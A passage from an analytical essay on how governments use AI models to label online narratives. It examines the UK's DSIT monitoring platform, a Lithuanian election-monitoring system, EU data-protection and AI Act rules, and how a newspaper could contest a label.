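The usual safeguard is to have a person make the decision. DSIT says that it does not use the data in Britain's monitoring platform for profiling or automated decisions. Even if that is true, a model may still have most of the influence. If software ranks posts or groups them under headings, analysts read what it shows them and never see the rest, so an article at the bottom of the ranking is missed without anyone deciding to ignore it. Readers also tend to move towards a label when an explanation accompanies it, as the Delaware experiment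 with news snippets found.

DSIT has not published what its analysts see on screen, so outsiders can't judge how independent the analysts' decisions are. Other departments mostly receive aggregated findings. A minister who sees a rising line on a chart therefore has less to check than McDonald, who could read the rationale for each grant and notice that some made no sense.

An agency could publish how often its analysts reject the model's labels, instead of an assurance that they review them. In the earlier example, where 2% of articles carried the hostile narrative, the model flagged 2,860 articles on side B and was wrong about 1,960 of them. Analysts who read the articles would reject about 69% of those flags. If they rejected only 5%, their approval would be a formality. In the NEH case, the government could not produce a single rejected rationale, so the rate was apparently zero.

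Courts and legislators have begun to consider whether the person who signs a decision had a real part in making it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It ruled that producing a score was an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it, even though a bank employee signed the refusal. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it.

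By that standard, a label that officials almost always follow could count as the decision, though the condition about significant effects limits this a good deal. Cancelling a scholar's grant would surely meet that condition, but an entry in a weekly briefing probably would not.

### Political opinions in European law

The GDPR also forbids processing data that reveal a person's political opinions, unless an exception applies. In its legal study of Lithuania's election-monitoring system, MRU warns that the risk of processing such data is greater around elections because ordinary political discussion can reveal or imply political opinions. It adds that automatically assessing an account's behaviour may amount to profiling.

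Suppose a ministry's software labels an article by a named columnist "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy". The article was already public, but the label is new data about the columnist's politics. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing data that reveals political opinions applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. Similarly, McMahon held that a mistaken DEI label could still violate the First Amendment.

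Three exceptions could help the ministry. The first covers data that people have plainly made public themselves. This fits the columnist's words, but probably not a conclusion such as "pro-Kremlin" that somebody else drew from them. The second lets governments process such data for reasons of substantial public interest, under a law that is proportionate and contains safeguards. A ministry relying on it has to be able to name that law. The third, for research and statistics, suits a university's narrative observatory better than a ministry that intends to act on individual results.

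The GDPR also does not cover national security. Police forces follow a separate EU directive, and the EU's own institutions, including the EEAS, follow a parallel regulation. The same map could therefore come under different rules in an intelligence service, a culture ministry and a university. MRU says the legal classification of the Lithuanian system may likewise change with the operator, the data and the use of the results, and recommends settling it before deployment.

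Under human rights law, a European can challenge an entry in a file in circumstances where an American would probably fail under *Laird v. Tatum*. John Catt, a British peace campaigner with no criminal record, asked the police in 2010 for the data they held on him and learned of 66 entries, most of them in records about other people or events. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the entries had violated his right to private life, partly because they revealed his political opinions. Police had arrested Catt twice at demonstrations, but the ruling was about the records. Most of the entries on Catt were incidental, so DSIT's assurance that its platform picks up names only incidentally is less comforting.

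MRU lists further rights that a labelling system can affect, including freedom of association. Parties, campaign groups and journalists routinely coordinate their messages, so a system has to tell covert manipulation from ordinary organising. The study also treats unequal error rates as a discrimination issue, since political opinion and language are protected grounds under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The swap tests and the error rates for each side can therefore serve as legal evidence that a system treats political groups or languages differently.

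### An uncertain place in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It exempts systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. A narrative map that only officials read seems to be exempt, and its purpose is to observe voters' arguments, not to change their votes.

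The Lithuanian system is not meant to persuade anyone, but it is used around elections, and its results may influence how institutions respond to political activity online. The MRU study therefore leaves the system's classification open, because it depends on the intended purpose, users, outputs and consequences. A system that began as a research tool could change category once an election authority started to act on its alerts.

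Other entries on the high-risk list could apply in some cases, such as certain uses by police or immigration authorities. An agency might claim the exemption for listed systems that only prepare material for a human assessor, but that exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It bans AI that infers people's political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, but has no equivalent ban on inferring them from what people write.

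The classification matters because the high-risk duties address many of the weaknesses of narrative mapping. Developers have to examine their data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can avoid relying on it too much. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. Outside the high-risk class, most of this is voluntary. An agency can adopt the duties anyway, which would be sensible given the doubt about the classification.

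The EU's Digital Services Act places no direct duties on the ministry that does the labelling. It requires very large platforms to deal with risks to elections and public debate, but MRU notes that a system does not become a platform merely by analysing what people post on one.

### How an outlet could contest its label

Suppose a regional newspaper prints an interview with a farmer who blames sanctions for the price of fertiliser. A ministry's model labels the interview "Western sanctions will backfire", and a briefing lists the newspaper as a frequent carrier of that narrative.

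The editor may never find out. The NEH grantees learned of ChatGPT's role only because a judge insisted on seeing the files, nine months after the cancellations. The newspaper can file a freedom of information request, but DSIT refused to release key documents about its platform in response to one. Data protection law protects only living people, so it does not help the newspaper as a company, but the journalist who wrote the article, or the farmer, could ask the ministry what data it holds about them, as Catt did.

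If the newspaper does learn of the label, its options depend on what the ministry did with it:

- For a public listing, it can complain and threaten to sue. This worked for the Dutch outlets in EUvsDisinfo.
- EU sanctions come with written reasons, and the target can ask the General Court to annul them. But the court accepted that the Council did not have to hear RT France before banning it, because of the urgency at the start of the war, and a target's assets stay frozen while the case runs.
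- After a referral, the newspaper can appeal to the platform, which may say that it applied its own rules.
- An internal briefing offers no formal decision to appeal against, even if the ministry afterwards stops placing advertisements in the newspaper.

MRU says that when a system's output contributes to a consequential decision, the people affected should get a meaningful explanation, a review and a remedy. It also says that the Lithuanian system should never remove content, suspend accounts or declare anything illegal, and that any such step would need its own legal basis and a competent authority. This is a good rule, but it protects people only if the authority re-examines the evidence rather than simply acting on the alert. It also doesn't help when harm occurs without a decision, as with the advertisements.

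To challenge the label, the newspaper would need the text the ministry labelled, the label's definition, the exact prompt, the model version and the name of the person who approved the result. It could then show that the article quotes the farmer without endorsing the claim, or ask for a new run with its own name removed. The model's explanation would be of little use. ChatGPT's reasons for the whaling museum and the Boston concerts were fluent, which was part of the problem. If the ministry deletes posts and labels after about three months, as DSIT usually does with personal data, the evidence may be gone before the newspaper hears of the label.

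A single newspaper can't show from its own records that the system is skewed, because that requires the error rates for each political side, and only the ministry has the data to calculate them. American grantees got around a similar difficulty by suing together. McMahon let them proceed as a class because the same officials had applied the same process to everyone, so nobody had to prove the merits of each grant. A press association could make the same kind of argument about a codebook or prompt that a ministry applies to every newspaper.

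Successfully disputing one article's label would barely change the chart, because it would remove only one item from a total of 2,860. Ministers who received last month's briefing will not see the correction unless somebody sends it to them. To change the chart noticeably, the ministry would have to revise the definition or the prompt, label the whole collection again and reissue the figures.
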